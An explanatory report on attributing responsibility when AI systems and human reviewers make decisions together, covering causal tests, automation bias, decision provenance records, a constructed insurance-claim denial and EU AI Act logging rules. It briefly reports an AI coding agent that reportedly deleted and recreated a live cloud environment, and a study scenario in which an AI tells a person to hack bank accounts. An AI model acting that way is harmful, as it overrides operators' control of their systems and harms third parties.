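# Attributing responsibility for decisions made jointly by AI systems and human staff

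## What has to be settled when a joint decision does harm

Insurers, hospitals, banks and public agencies now make many joint decisions, meaning decisions to which both an AI system and a member of staff contribute. The system processes a file and produces a recommendation, such as "deny this claim". The reviewer, the member of staff who must act on the recommendation, sees it before deciding and then approves, changes or rejects it. A reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override.

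*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes American state laws enacted in 2026 that require human oversight when a health insurer using AI decides against a patient. Four states passed bills in 2025 against the use of AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it. Similarly, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal in WISeR, its programme of AI-assisted prior authorization (approval that a provider seeks before giving a treatment). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them, and that WISeR's vendors earn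 money from the spending they avert. If the objection is right, some wrong refusals will pass clinician review, and someone will have to find out why.

### How an AI system and a person share a decision

These laws are written for arrangements in which the AI system recommends and a person approves or overrides each case. How much the person adds depends on what their answer can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses "endpoint action" for cases where a person makes one real choice at the end of the machine's work, and "trivial monitoring" for cases where the person can only let the process run or stop it. A reviewer with a working override button formally has an endpoint action, but if they approve whatever appears, the arrangement has become trivial monitoring, even if the software has not changed. The paper also describes a closer collaboration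 with many exchanges between person and machine, which gives the person more influence but makes it harder to tell afterwards whose input had which effect.

In some arrangements, the AI system decides most cases alone and passes on only the uncertain ones. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a small version for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their model estimated the probability of pneumonia and decided the case itself if the estimate fell below a lower threshold or above an upper one. It passed the remaining cases to a "doctor", simulated by a stronger neural network. Of the 158 errors they counted, 156 never reached the doctor, because the weaker model was confident and wrong. A doctor would have no part in such errors, so an inquiry has to look at the people who chose the model and set the thresholds.

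In a third kind of arrangement, the AI system acts continuously while a person watches and may step in. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. As Chiodo and colleagues recount from the federal investigation, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, including as another vehicle and as a bicycle. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is roughly a human reaction time, so the warning was useless. The driver had also been inattentive, looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone.

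### Cause, blame and liability

People who ask who was "responsible" for harm from a joint decision may want to know what caused it, who deserves blame, or who must answer or pay for it. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these three senses from a fourth, the duties that come with a role.

Causal contribution is how far a party's conduct brought about the harm or made it more likely. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for it with the NESS condition from legal theory, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. To apply the test, one lists conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. Each condition was a cause if the rest would not have been enough without it. A harm can have several causes, and software can be one of them.

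The more familiar test uses a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Qi and colleagues define it formally. They describe the decision as a set of equations in which each variable depends on others and on background factors *E* that nobody controls. They then restrict the background factors to those that fit what was observed, replacing P(*E*) with P(*E* | **X** = **x**). Finally, they set one variable to a new value and recompute the outcome. In effect, they keep the claim, the reviewer and the afternoon the same, change one thing, and work out the result. The simple counterfactual test fails when each of two faults would have caused the harm alone. Removing just one would not have prevented the harm, so the test identifies neither as a cause, while the NESS condition identifies both.

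The question of blameworthiness is whether a party that contributed to the harm deserves blame, given what it knew and could do. According to Porter and colleagues, a party deserves blame only if it was a cause of the harm, could in practice have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. They hold that an AI system cannot meet these conditions, because it cannot choose to act differently.

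Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. Negligence is the most common route to liability in common-law countries. To prove it, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Under vicarious liability, an employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit. AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot be liable.

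Even in a simple case, the questions of what caused the harm, who deserves blame and who must pay can have different answers. Suppose a hospital technician carelessly enters a patient's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 40, so the dosing software recommends double the right dose. A pharmacist who never meets the patient and has only the entered weight to go by approves the dose, and the patient falls ill. The technician's entry, the software's output and the pharmacist's approval all caused the illness, but only the technician deserves blame. The hospital will probably have to pay, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

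Intuition is a poor guide to who is responsible for a harmful joint decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants considered a case where an AI system instructs a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person does so. They judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, and more blameworthy. That may be right in this case. But an investigator with the same leaning who examines a claims department's decision may settle on the human reviewer before looking at anything else. This would help to create what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

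### Four findings an inquiry can reach

An inquiry can locate the fault in the model, the reviewer, the interaction between them, or the working conditions. "Fault" here means that something went wrong there; whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question. More than one of these findings can be true of the same harm, as in the Tempe crash.

A fault in the model includes faults in its data and configuration. The trained network may work correctly while the software around it supplies the wrong documents, applies an outdated rule or uses a badly chosen threshold. A fault in the reviewer is a failure by someone who had the time, information and authority to do better. This is the easiest finding to make. Chiodo and colleagues mention a sports stadium where two firearms got through an automated security-scanning system and "human error" was blamed, though better integration of staff and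 machine could have prevented it.

An interaction error, which belongs to neither party alone, is one that the reviewer made after seeing the system's recommendation and would not have made without it. Its best-known source is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations do not necessarily help. In another study the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper and made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation.

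The organisation sets the conditions of work: time, targets, training, staffing and the real freedom to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff were formally supposed to validate each notice, but many passed them on without proper review while management set volume targets. The EDPS discusses Robodebt under operators' intentions, but it fits at least as well under conditions of work because the targets came from management.

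These four findings condense the five categories of failure that Chiodo and colleagues use: machine components, workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures. Workflow and outside pressures both fall under conditions of work here. Chiodo and colleagues count automation bias as a failure of the human component, with some justification, since the human fails to check. But a reviewer who decides well alone and badly after a wrong recommendation needs a different remedy from one who decides badly either way, and putting both under one heading would hide that difference.

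### Why "a human signed it" and "the AI was wrong" settle so little

A signature is evidence that a person's act contributed to the harm, but not that the person examined anything. Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) reproduces an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum into the insurer Cigna, whose doctors could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Together, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the plaintiffs' lawyers concluded that a person working at that speed can only be confirming an algorithm's decisions in bulk. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", as InsuranceNewsNet's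 *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes under the influence of a system's recommendations. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on those recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated. A staff member's signature on such a decision does not establish that their failure to review it caused the harm, because someone who had examined the case might have decided the same way. Whether the signer is to blame depends on what they could see and were free to do. The signer's employer may owe compensation, or nobody may be liable if no one breached a duty.

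Saying "the AI was wrong" does not settle responsibility either. A recommendation does no harm until somebody approves it, and that person might have made the same mistake without the AI. In the X-ray experiment of Qi and colleagues, the stand-in doctor working alone would also have made 85 of the 158 errors. An AI system also cannot bear blame or liability. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that calling a system's behaviour "autonomous" tends to cut short the search for who is responsible. People chose the objectives and permissions behind that behaviour and decided to deploy the system.

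Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times account of an interruption to Amazon's cloud service in December 2025. Engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Both accounts can be true, since the agent may have chosen the deletion and an employee's overly broad permissions may have allowed it. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which changes the conditions under which the work is done.

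### A constructed case: the denied claim

The following case is invented, but the Cigna figures suggest that it is plausible. An insurer uses a model that recommends paying or denying claims, and a nurse approves or overrides each recommendation. One patient's file contains a hospital letter proving that the treatment is necessary. The retrieval step, the software that selects documents from the file for the model, leaves the letter out, and the model recommends denial. The nurse, who has a quota of 400 claims per eight-hour shift, approves the denial after 9 seconds without opening the documents tab. The patient goes untreated.

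That quota allows 72 seconds per claim, with no breaks. A nurse who spent 9 seconds on every claim would finish the day's work in an hour, so the quota alone does not explain the 9 seconds. It might partly explain them if the nurse saves time on claims that look routine to spend several minutes on the hard ones. Each of the four findings has some fact in its favour, and each depends on something the story leaves out.

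| Possible finding | Fact that points to it | What the inquiry still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the model | The retrieval step left out the letter | Whether the model would have recommended payment with the letter |
| Fault in the reviewer | The nurse did not open the documents tab | Whether a careful nurse under the same quota would have opened it |
| Fault in the interaction | The nurse saw "deny" before deciding | Whether the same nurse, with no recommendation, would have paid the claim |
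| Fault in the conditions of work | 72 seconds per claim | Whether anyone can check a file in that time, and what happens to nurses who fall behind |

Most entries in the last column are counterfactuals, and memory is weak evidence for them because a nurse who handles 400 claims a day is unlikely to remember this one. The insurer can test them only if it began keeping decision provenance before the claim came in. Decision provenance is a record of the inputs to a decision, the steps that produced it, and its effects.

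## Deciding what to record about each decision

An insurer cannot know which of the 400 claims a nurse handles each day will end in harm, so it has to choose what to record before any of them arrives and record the same things for all of them.

### Decision provenance and reviewability

Scientists record where their data came from and how they processed it, so that others can repeat the work. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes keeping similar records for decisions, covering staff actions and software configuration as well as data. The proposal is meant for systems with many parts that belong to different organisations. For example, a sensor may feed readings to a model, which writes its predictions to a database, which a second model reads before acting. If the sensor is faulty, an investigator who examines only the second model will find nothing wrong with it,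 but a record of the whole chain lets the investigator trace the error back to the sensor. The record might instead show that the readings were sound and that a designer chose poor data or a model unsuited to the job.

The denied claim is a short chain of this kind. The model's recommendation may have been reasonable given the documents it received, but an insurer that stored only that recommendation and the nurse's approval would never discover that a letter was missing. Records of the whole chain also show which organisation ran each part and so which may be liable, such as a supplier that operates the retrieval software. Singh and colleagues add that the same records can clear an organisation that did its part properly.

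Software can capture these records in two ways. With "disclosed" provenance, developers program an application to log specific things, so the log holds only what they thought to include. With "observed" provenance, the platform underneath, such as the operating system, logs the movement of data between programs. This misses less, but the logs are enormous and hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues expect that a full record will need both, plus manual entries for things software cannot observe, such as what an employee was thinking. In the claims department, the platform can log which files the retrieval step read. The application has to log whether the nurse opened the documents tab, and only the nurse can supply a reason.

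Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extended the record back to an organisation's decision to buy or build a system, and forward to any later investigation. They call a process reviewable if its records allow people to assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. They took the approach from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally asks whether the body reached it properly, not whether it was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They may take advice, but they may not hand the whole decision to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues propose examining private companies' decisions step by step in the same way, but not holding the companies to these rules.

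They divide the process into four stages. The last column of the table applies each stage to the constructed insurer.

| Stage | Steps | What the insurer might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | The reasons for buying the model, the savings that managers expected, the supplier's duty to open its records |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which past claims the developers trained on, and how well the system handled long files in tests |
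| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Training given to nurses, a record of each decision, what happened to the patient afterwards |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the records, what they found, what the insurer changed |

The early stages matter to the denied claim because somebody set the quota long before the nurse opened the file. If managers set it assuming that nurses would only glance at denials, the memo setting the quota is better evidence of working conditions than anything the software logged that day.

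Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what people actually do, since daily practice often differs from written procedure, such as the insurer's manual, which probably tells nurses to read the documents. They also advise against recording everything, which takes up storage, endangers privacy and can make the important facts hard to find. Records should be accurate, relevant and comprehensible to the people who may demand an explanation, and proportionate to how much they need to know. An incomplete record can also make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place. If the insurer logs every click but not the quota, all its evidence will be about the nurse, even if the quota caused the problem.

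### The claim as entities, activities and agents

The insurer, its software supplier and a cloud company may each hold part of the record, so they need a common way to write it down. Singh and colleagues point to PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a letter or a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities, often using some and generating others. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity, or for what another agent does. Agents can be people, organisations or running software. "Responsibility" here covers almost any role in what happened, so listing a model as an agent does not imply that it can deserve blame or be liable.

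In these terms, the denied claim consists of three activities.

| Activity | What it used | What it generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The claim file, containing six documents | A set of five documents | The retrieval software |
| Assessment | The five documents and the prompt | The recommendation to deny | The model |
| Review | The recommendation and the claim summary on the screen | The denial | The nurse, acting on behalf of the insurer |

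PROV calls the last relationship delegation, and the party that delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The standard also lets the insurer attach a "plan" to the review, meaning the steps the agent intended to follow. The plan could include the review procedure and its quota.

A list of what happened does not by itself show what was left out. An investigator can see that the letter is missing only by comparing the five retrieved documents with the full contents of the file, so the record needs both lists. The same is true of the review, where the five documents do not appear in the "used" column because the nurse never opened them. Under W3C's definition of usage, an activity cannot have been affected by an entity before it began to use it, so the contents of those documents did not influence the nurse's approval.

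The link between the recommendation and the denial is harder to record. PROV has a relation called derivation, which holds when one entity influenced the making of another. W3C warns that an activity can use one entity and produce another without the second being derived from the first. The nurse saw the recommendation but may have based the denial on the summary alone. Automatically marking the denial as derived from the recommendation would therefore prejudge one of the inquiry's main questions. The software should record that the nurse saw the recommendation and leave investigators to add the derivation if they can prove it.

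### What to record about the model

PROV defines how to structure a record but not what to include in it. Cobbe and colleagues say that inputs, outputs, parameters, versions and how information appears to users are generally worth recording, but they leave the detailed choices to each organisation. The fields below suit a department where a reviewer approves or overrides recommendations.

An investigator first has to know which model made the recommendation. The record should give the model's exact version, since a supplier may update a model without changing its name, and the version of the retrieval software. It should also include the insurer's settings for the system, such as any threshold for recommending denial and the temperature, a number that controls how much randomness enters a language model's output. Nobody can run the same system again without the versions and settings.

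The prompt, which is the full text the model received, including the insurer's standing instructions, shows what the insurer asked the model to do. If the instructions were to recommend denial whenever proof of necessity is absent, the missing letter would determine the recommendation. The list of retrieved documents shows what evidence the model had. It should identify the exact version of each document, in case someone later replaces or corrects one.

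The output shows what the model recommended and on what grounds. The insurer should store all of it, because the nurse's screen may have displayed only part. If the output includes a confidence figure, that figure is relevant to whether the system should have flagged the claim as doubtful. A high figure is weak evidence that the recommendation was sound, as the confident errors in the X-ray experiment showed.

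### What to record about the reviewer

The record should identify who decided, so that investigators know whose training, workload and permissions to look into. It should include the person's qualifications where a law or programme requires a licensed clinician. It should also capture what the screen showed, because that determines what the reviewer could have known without further effort. A large red "deny" above the patient's details may have a different effect from a small note below them. The insurer can store the version of the page layout and the data that filled it, then rebuild the page later, so it does not need to film the screen.

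The log of what the reviewer opened shows what else they consulted, but it also needs to record what each item contained. If the documents tab had held only the five retrieved documents, the nurse would not have found the letter there, so not opening the tab would have made no difference.

Time spent helps to show whether the reviewer could have checked the file. It measures how long the claim was on the screen, not how much attention the reviewer paid to it. It is also of little use without the times for the nurse's other claims that day, which would show whether 9 seconds was unusual.

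The most direct evidence of what a nurse would have decided alone is the view they formed before seeing the recommendation. The software can record that view by hiding the recommendation until the nurse enters a provisional decision. A nurse who enters "pay" and then approves a denial has probably changed course because of the recommendation. But a provisional decision is of little use as evidence unless the nurse has read the file, and the quota leaves 72 seconds per claim. The insurer could ask for provisional decisions on a random one in fifty claims, or eight per nurse per day. The sample would probably not include a particular decision that later turned out to be harmful, but over some months it would show how often the recommendations change this nurse's decisions and whether those changes are improvements.

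The action is whether the reviewer ultimately approved, changed or rejected the recommendation. The reason is the reviewer's own explanation for that action. People can write a reason to justify a choice they made on other grounds, so it is better evidence of what the reviewer was prepared to defend than of what caused the decision. Requiring a reason only for overrides also makes disagreeing with the recommendation more work than agreeing with it.

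### What to record about the surroundings

Queue length is the amount of work waiting when the reviewer opened the claim, and the quota is the amount managers demanded. The quota entry should include what happens to staff who miss it. Authority to override depends on practice as well as permissions, as the Polish employment service showed. The record should therefore include the department's actual override rate and any instructions staff received about overriding, along with the formal permission.

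These facts are usually stored outside the claims software, in staffing systems and emails, and some change by the hour. The software should copy them into the record at the time of the decision, because anyone reconstructing them months later will tend to describe a normal day in the department rather than the day of the decision.

### The record for the denied claim

The completed record might look like this. Its entries are invented, like the claim.

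| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Claims model 4.2; retrieval software 1.8 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; full configuration saved |
| Prompt | Full text saved, including the insurer's standing instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Five of the six in the file; the hospital letter is absent |
| Output | "Deny: no evidence of medical necessity" |
| Confidence | 0.91, which the screen displayed as "high" |
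| Who decided | A licensed nurse, under a staff code |
| What the screen showed | The recommendation and a short claim summary, with no notice that the model had not seen the whole file |
| What the nurse opened | Nothing; the documents tab held all six documents |
| Time spent | 9 seconds |
| View before the recommendation | Not collected |
| Action | Approved the denial |
| Reason | None; the form asks for one only after an override |
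| Queue length | 212 claims waiting |
| Quota | 400 claims per eight-hour shift |
| Authority to override | Yes, with a written reason |

The model's stated grounds were accurate for the five retrieved documents but not for the full file. The nurse could have found the letter by opening one tab, but nothing on the screen suggested a need to look. An investigator could not have learned either fact from a record containing only a recommendation and a signature. However, the two fields that would reveal most about the nurse's own judgement are empty, and the record does not show why the retrieval step left the letter out.

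### Two proposals from 2026

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), sets out a draft open standard for recording work that people share with AI agents. It concentrates on what the reviewer did and why. When a person changes an agent's draft, the CHAP record holds the original, an itemised list of the changes, the result, the person's identity and reason, and the policies that applied. It can also hold a yes-or-no entry, "intent_preserved", which shows whether the reviewer expressed the same decision better (yes) or replaced it with a different one (no).

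In one invented example, a law firm's partner reviews a contract that a junior colleague has approved with an AI assistant's help. The partner raises the liability cap from 12 months' fees to 24 because the client belongs to a class with special terms. This replaces the decision, so the entry is "no". In another example, a customer-service worker makes a reply about a damaged order sound warmer and adds a sentence telling the customer that the worker has requested a goodwill credit. The entry is "yes", although some people would call the added sentence a new decision. The protocol does not check the entry, so an organisation that wants to count these cases will need its own rule for when an edit becomes a new decision.

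CHAP calls both kinds of change an override, but for attribution only replacing the decision should count as one, since editing the wording leaves the recommendation standing. If an insurer counted them together, a department whose nurses changed a tenth of all recommendations might look vigilant when the nurses had mostly reworded letters to patients. Shahid and colleagues note that the remedies differ too, since frequent edits suggest that the agent decides correctly but words its decisions badly, while frequent replacements suggest that it decides badly. They also caution against treating a reviewer's correction as the truth, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

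CHAP would add less to the record of the denied claim, because the nurse changed nothing. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not protect against people who approve without reading. It does let reviewers formally abstain, and it records abstentions separately from silence or a missed deadline. A nurse with 72 seconds to review a thick file could abstain to indicate that the claim needs more time.

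In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) compared what an auditor can learn from a detailed decision record and from an ordinary log. Brain API is a design for software that receives a goal, considers several ways of achieving it, discards those that break a policy and selects one of the rest. Its record is meant to include the goal, the policies in force, the circumstances, every option considered, the option chosen, and the reasons for choosing it and rejecting the others. The ordinary log came from admission control, in which software checks a single proposed change to a computer system and admits or rejects it.

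Chernov posed six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards: whether the system admitted the request, why it rejected anything it did reject, which option it chose, what else it considered, whether an acceptable alternative existed, and whether someone could reproduce the choice. An auditor could answer all six from the decision record, but only the first two from the other source.

Chernov wrote both the software and the questions, and two of the questions are about alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. The comparison covered only ten decisions. In the reproduction test, Chernov reapplied the selection rule to the recorded options and got the original choice all ten times. This shows that the records were consistent, but the test would not detect a mistake in the recorded policy checks. The prototype also scored full marks without recording the circumstances of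 a decision, so none of the six questions can have depended on them, though anyone auditing the denied claim would soon ask about the quota.

The idea of recording rejected options is still useful. In the claims system, the equivalent is a list of the documents that the retrieval step considered and left out, with the reason for each. Unlike the record above, that list would show whether the software ranked the letter too low, could not read it, or never found it.

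A full record still has to reach people who can use it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found that 37 clearly explained how the system's actions are logged, 6 where someone can stop the agent, and only 1 how an affected person can challenge the result. Organisations may have controls they do not publish, but the imbalance supports their point that a log is evidence for holding someone to account and cannot replace the procedure for doing so. They recommend drawing different views from one record for different readers. An auditor of the denied claim needs versions and permissions, while the patient needs to know what the insurer decided, on what authority, and how to get it corrected.

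### What the record costs

Most of the fields about the model require little beyond storage space, though the amount can be considerable. They also create a second copy of sensitive material, in this case a patient's medical documents. Shahid and colleagues suggest keeping the documents in a separate protected store. The log then needs only a reference to each document and a hash, a short code computed from the document's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

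Filling in the fields about the reviewer also takes working time. If a nurse spends ten seconds typing a reason for each of 400 claims, that takes 67 minutes, or about 14% of the shift. Unless the insurer lowers the quota to match, the nurse will have that much less time to check claims.

Record-keeping can also change the work it describes. *Accountability Capture*, a 2025 study by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, surveyed 100 practitioners who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants. In 87% of cases, the respondent's organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Of all respondents, 22% had seen staff change their behaviour after record-keeping began, in many cases for the better. One said that colleagues had become more careful when entering customers' details. But 23 respondents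 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who altered records in bulk to fit their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A log that preserves every earlier version would reveal such changes, but not an entry that was false from the start.

All the respondents had software development experience, most had worked for five years or less, and they were reporting on other people's conduct. Their answers show that evasion is common enough for an investigator to consider it, but they can't be used to estimate what share of claims nurses would evade a log.

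The study's title adapts an idea from Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations reorganise work so that computers can track it, and that workers then adjust to the tracking. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which employees who must attend the office tap their card at the entrance and leave soon after. Amazon responded by defining a visit as at least two hours. A nurse who knows that managers count opened tabs can likewise open every tab without reading any, so a field that records every tab as opened would not be evidence that the nurse had read them.

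### Limiting the surveillance of reviewers

Managers could learn little about a nurse from the record of one claim, but a year of records would show the nurse's pace through every shift and how often they disagreed with the model. Managers will be tempted to use these records to judge performance. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said that their organisation kept records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described colleagues who became depressed or less active under an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18% were concerned about reuse of the data. Ranking nurses by speed would penalise those who take the time to open documents, and would worsen the working conditions that the records are meant to show.

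Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit the use of such records for monitoring workers, and regular checks that the recorded categories still describe the work properly. They also draw on three data protection principles: keep records for a stated purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete them when they are no longer needed for it. The insurer could apply these principles by storing times and opened tabs under a staff code. An office outside the claims department would hold the key to the codes and release it only for an inquiry. Line managers would see only figures for the whole department. The insurer would not record keystrokes or webcam images, since none of the fields needs them. Unless the law requires keeping the timings longer, the insurer could delete them once the deadline for appeals and lawsuits had passed.

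Keeping less data can also mean losing evidence. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force's facial recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not recognise. Deleting the images protected those people's privacy but later made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. For the insurer, dropping the timings would spare nurses some scrutiny but leave them unable to show that they had checked a file with care. The insurer can avoid that loss by restricting who may see the timings and for what purpose.

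Nurses should be able to read their own records and add comments while they still remember the day. They should be able to see entries about the queue and the quota as well as their own clicks, because the queue and quota entries are the most likely to help a nurse whom the insurer blames for a denial.

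## What standards and laws require to be logged

The insurer in the constructed case chose what to record. Other organisations will have less choice, because laws and technical standards increasingly require AI systems to keep logs. Most of these rules are meant to help regulators and the system's provider (the organisation that supplies it) check that the system works properly. Someone investigating a joint decision also needs to know what the reviewer saw and did, which the rules cover much less well.

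### The EU AI Act

The main logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that form part of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging article now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

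The model in the denied claim might not count as high-risk even if the insurer operated in Europe. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including healthcare. It does not expressly mention a private insurer's decision to pay or deny a claim. A public health service that used the same model to refuse treatment would find it much harder to argue that the Act did not apply.

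Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs, all concerning the system's behaviour. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation. As appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act does not list the data to record, so the provider has to work that out from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. If the provider of the claims model had identified missing documents as a risk, the logs would probably show what the retrieval step returned. Otherwise, they might contain nothing about the hospital letter.

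Article 12(3) sets a more specific minimum for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item follows from Article 14(5), which generally bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. No other provision of the Act requires logs to identify the people who checked a result.

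The provider of a hiring, credit or benefits system can therefore satisfy Article 12 with logs that don't identify a reviewer. An investigator might learn from these logs what the system recommended, but would need the deployer's own records to find out who approved it and what that person had looked at. Even the biometric logs need only identify the verifiers, so they can show that two people confirmed a match but not whether the second simply agreed with the first.

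Some compliance tools set a higher standard than the Act. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks companies' answers to compliance questionnaires for gaps. Its list of mandatory log fields includes an operator ID for every high-risk system. A company that followed the list would be better prepared for an inquiry, but it could cite Article 12 as the reason for logging the ID only if its system performed remote biometric identification.

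Article 14, which deals with the reviewer more directly, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. But Article 14 does not require anyone to record whether a reviewer was aware of the bias in a particular case, or had time to resist it. The claims system's override button and a training slide about automation bias might partly satisfy the article, but neither would help to explain the nurse's 9 seconds.

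Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, many deployers point to an organisation chart, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP article recommends keeping evidence of who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, what should cause them to intervene, and where they can escalate a problem. This evidence, which is largely about how the organisation arranged the work, would help an investigator judge whether the nurse was free to disagree, but it would not show what the nurse did with a particular claim.

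The Act also requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months may be too short for a medical claim. A patient who is refused treatment in January might not learn until the autumn that the delay allowed the illness to spread, and by then an insurer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them. The insurer could hardly call six months "appropriate" if its own appeals process ran for a year, but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the insurer.

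### Two draft standards on logging

Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, will supply most of the details that the Act leaves open. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Few providers are likely to log much more than the standard requires, so many investigators will have records of little beyond the events it lists.

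Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and covers how AI systems should keep logs. prEN 18229-1 is European, draws on the international standard and ties it to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached enquiry, when national standards bodies and other interested parties comment. A July data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed both as under development. The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

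The European draft used to have a wider scope. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, still gave the draft's subject as "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight". The draft is now divided into three parts, with logging in the first and human oversight in the third. This division is convenient for drafting, but someone investigating a joint decision needs a record that combines the two.

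For the purposes of Article 12, CEN's draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The claims model could meet both conditions, because it was the approved version and was assessing claims, as intended, when it recommended denial without having received the letter. The definition does not cover what the nurse did next. The draft's table of contents lists "natural persons involved in review" only under remote biometric identification, as in the Act.

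Two other features of the draft would help an investigator. First, its definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, so the retrieval step's failure to return a document from the file could count as an event, as could a reviewer's failure to open the file before approving. The provider would still have to decide in advance to log these omissions. Second, if the provider has identified a possible harm that would be irreversible, it must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a patient whose illness may become untreatable, that could be much longer than six months.

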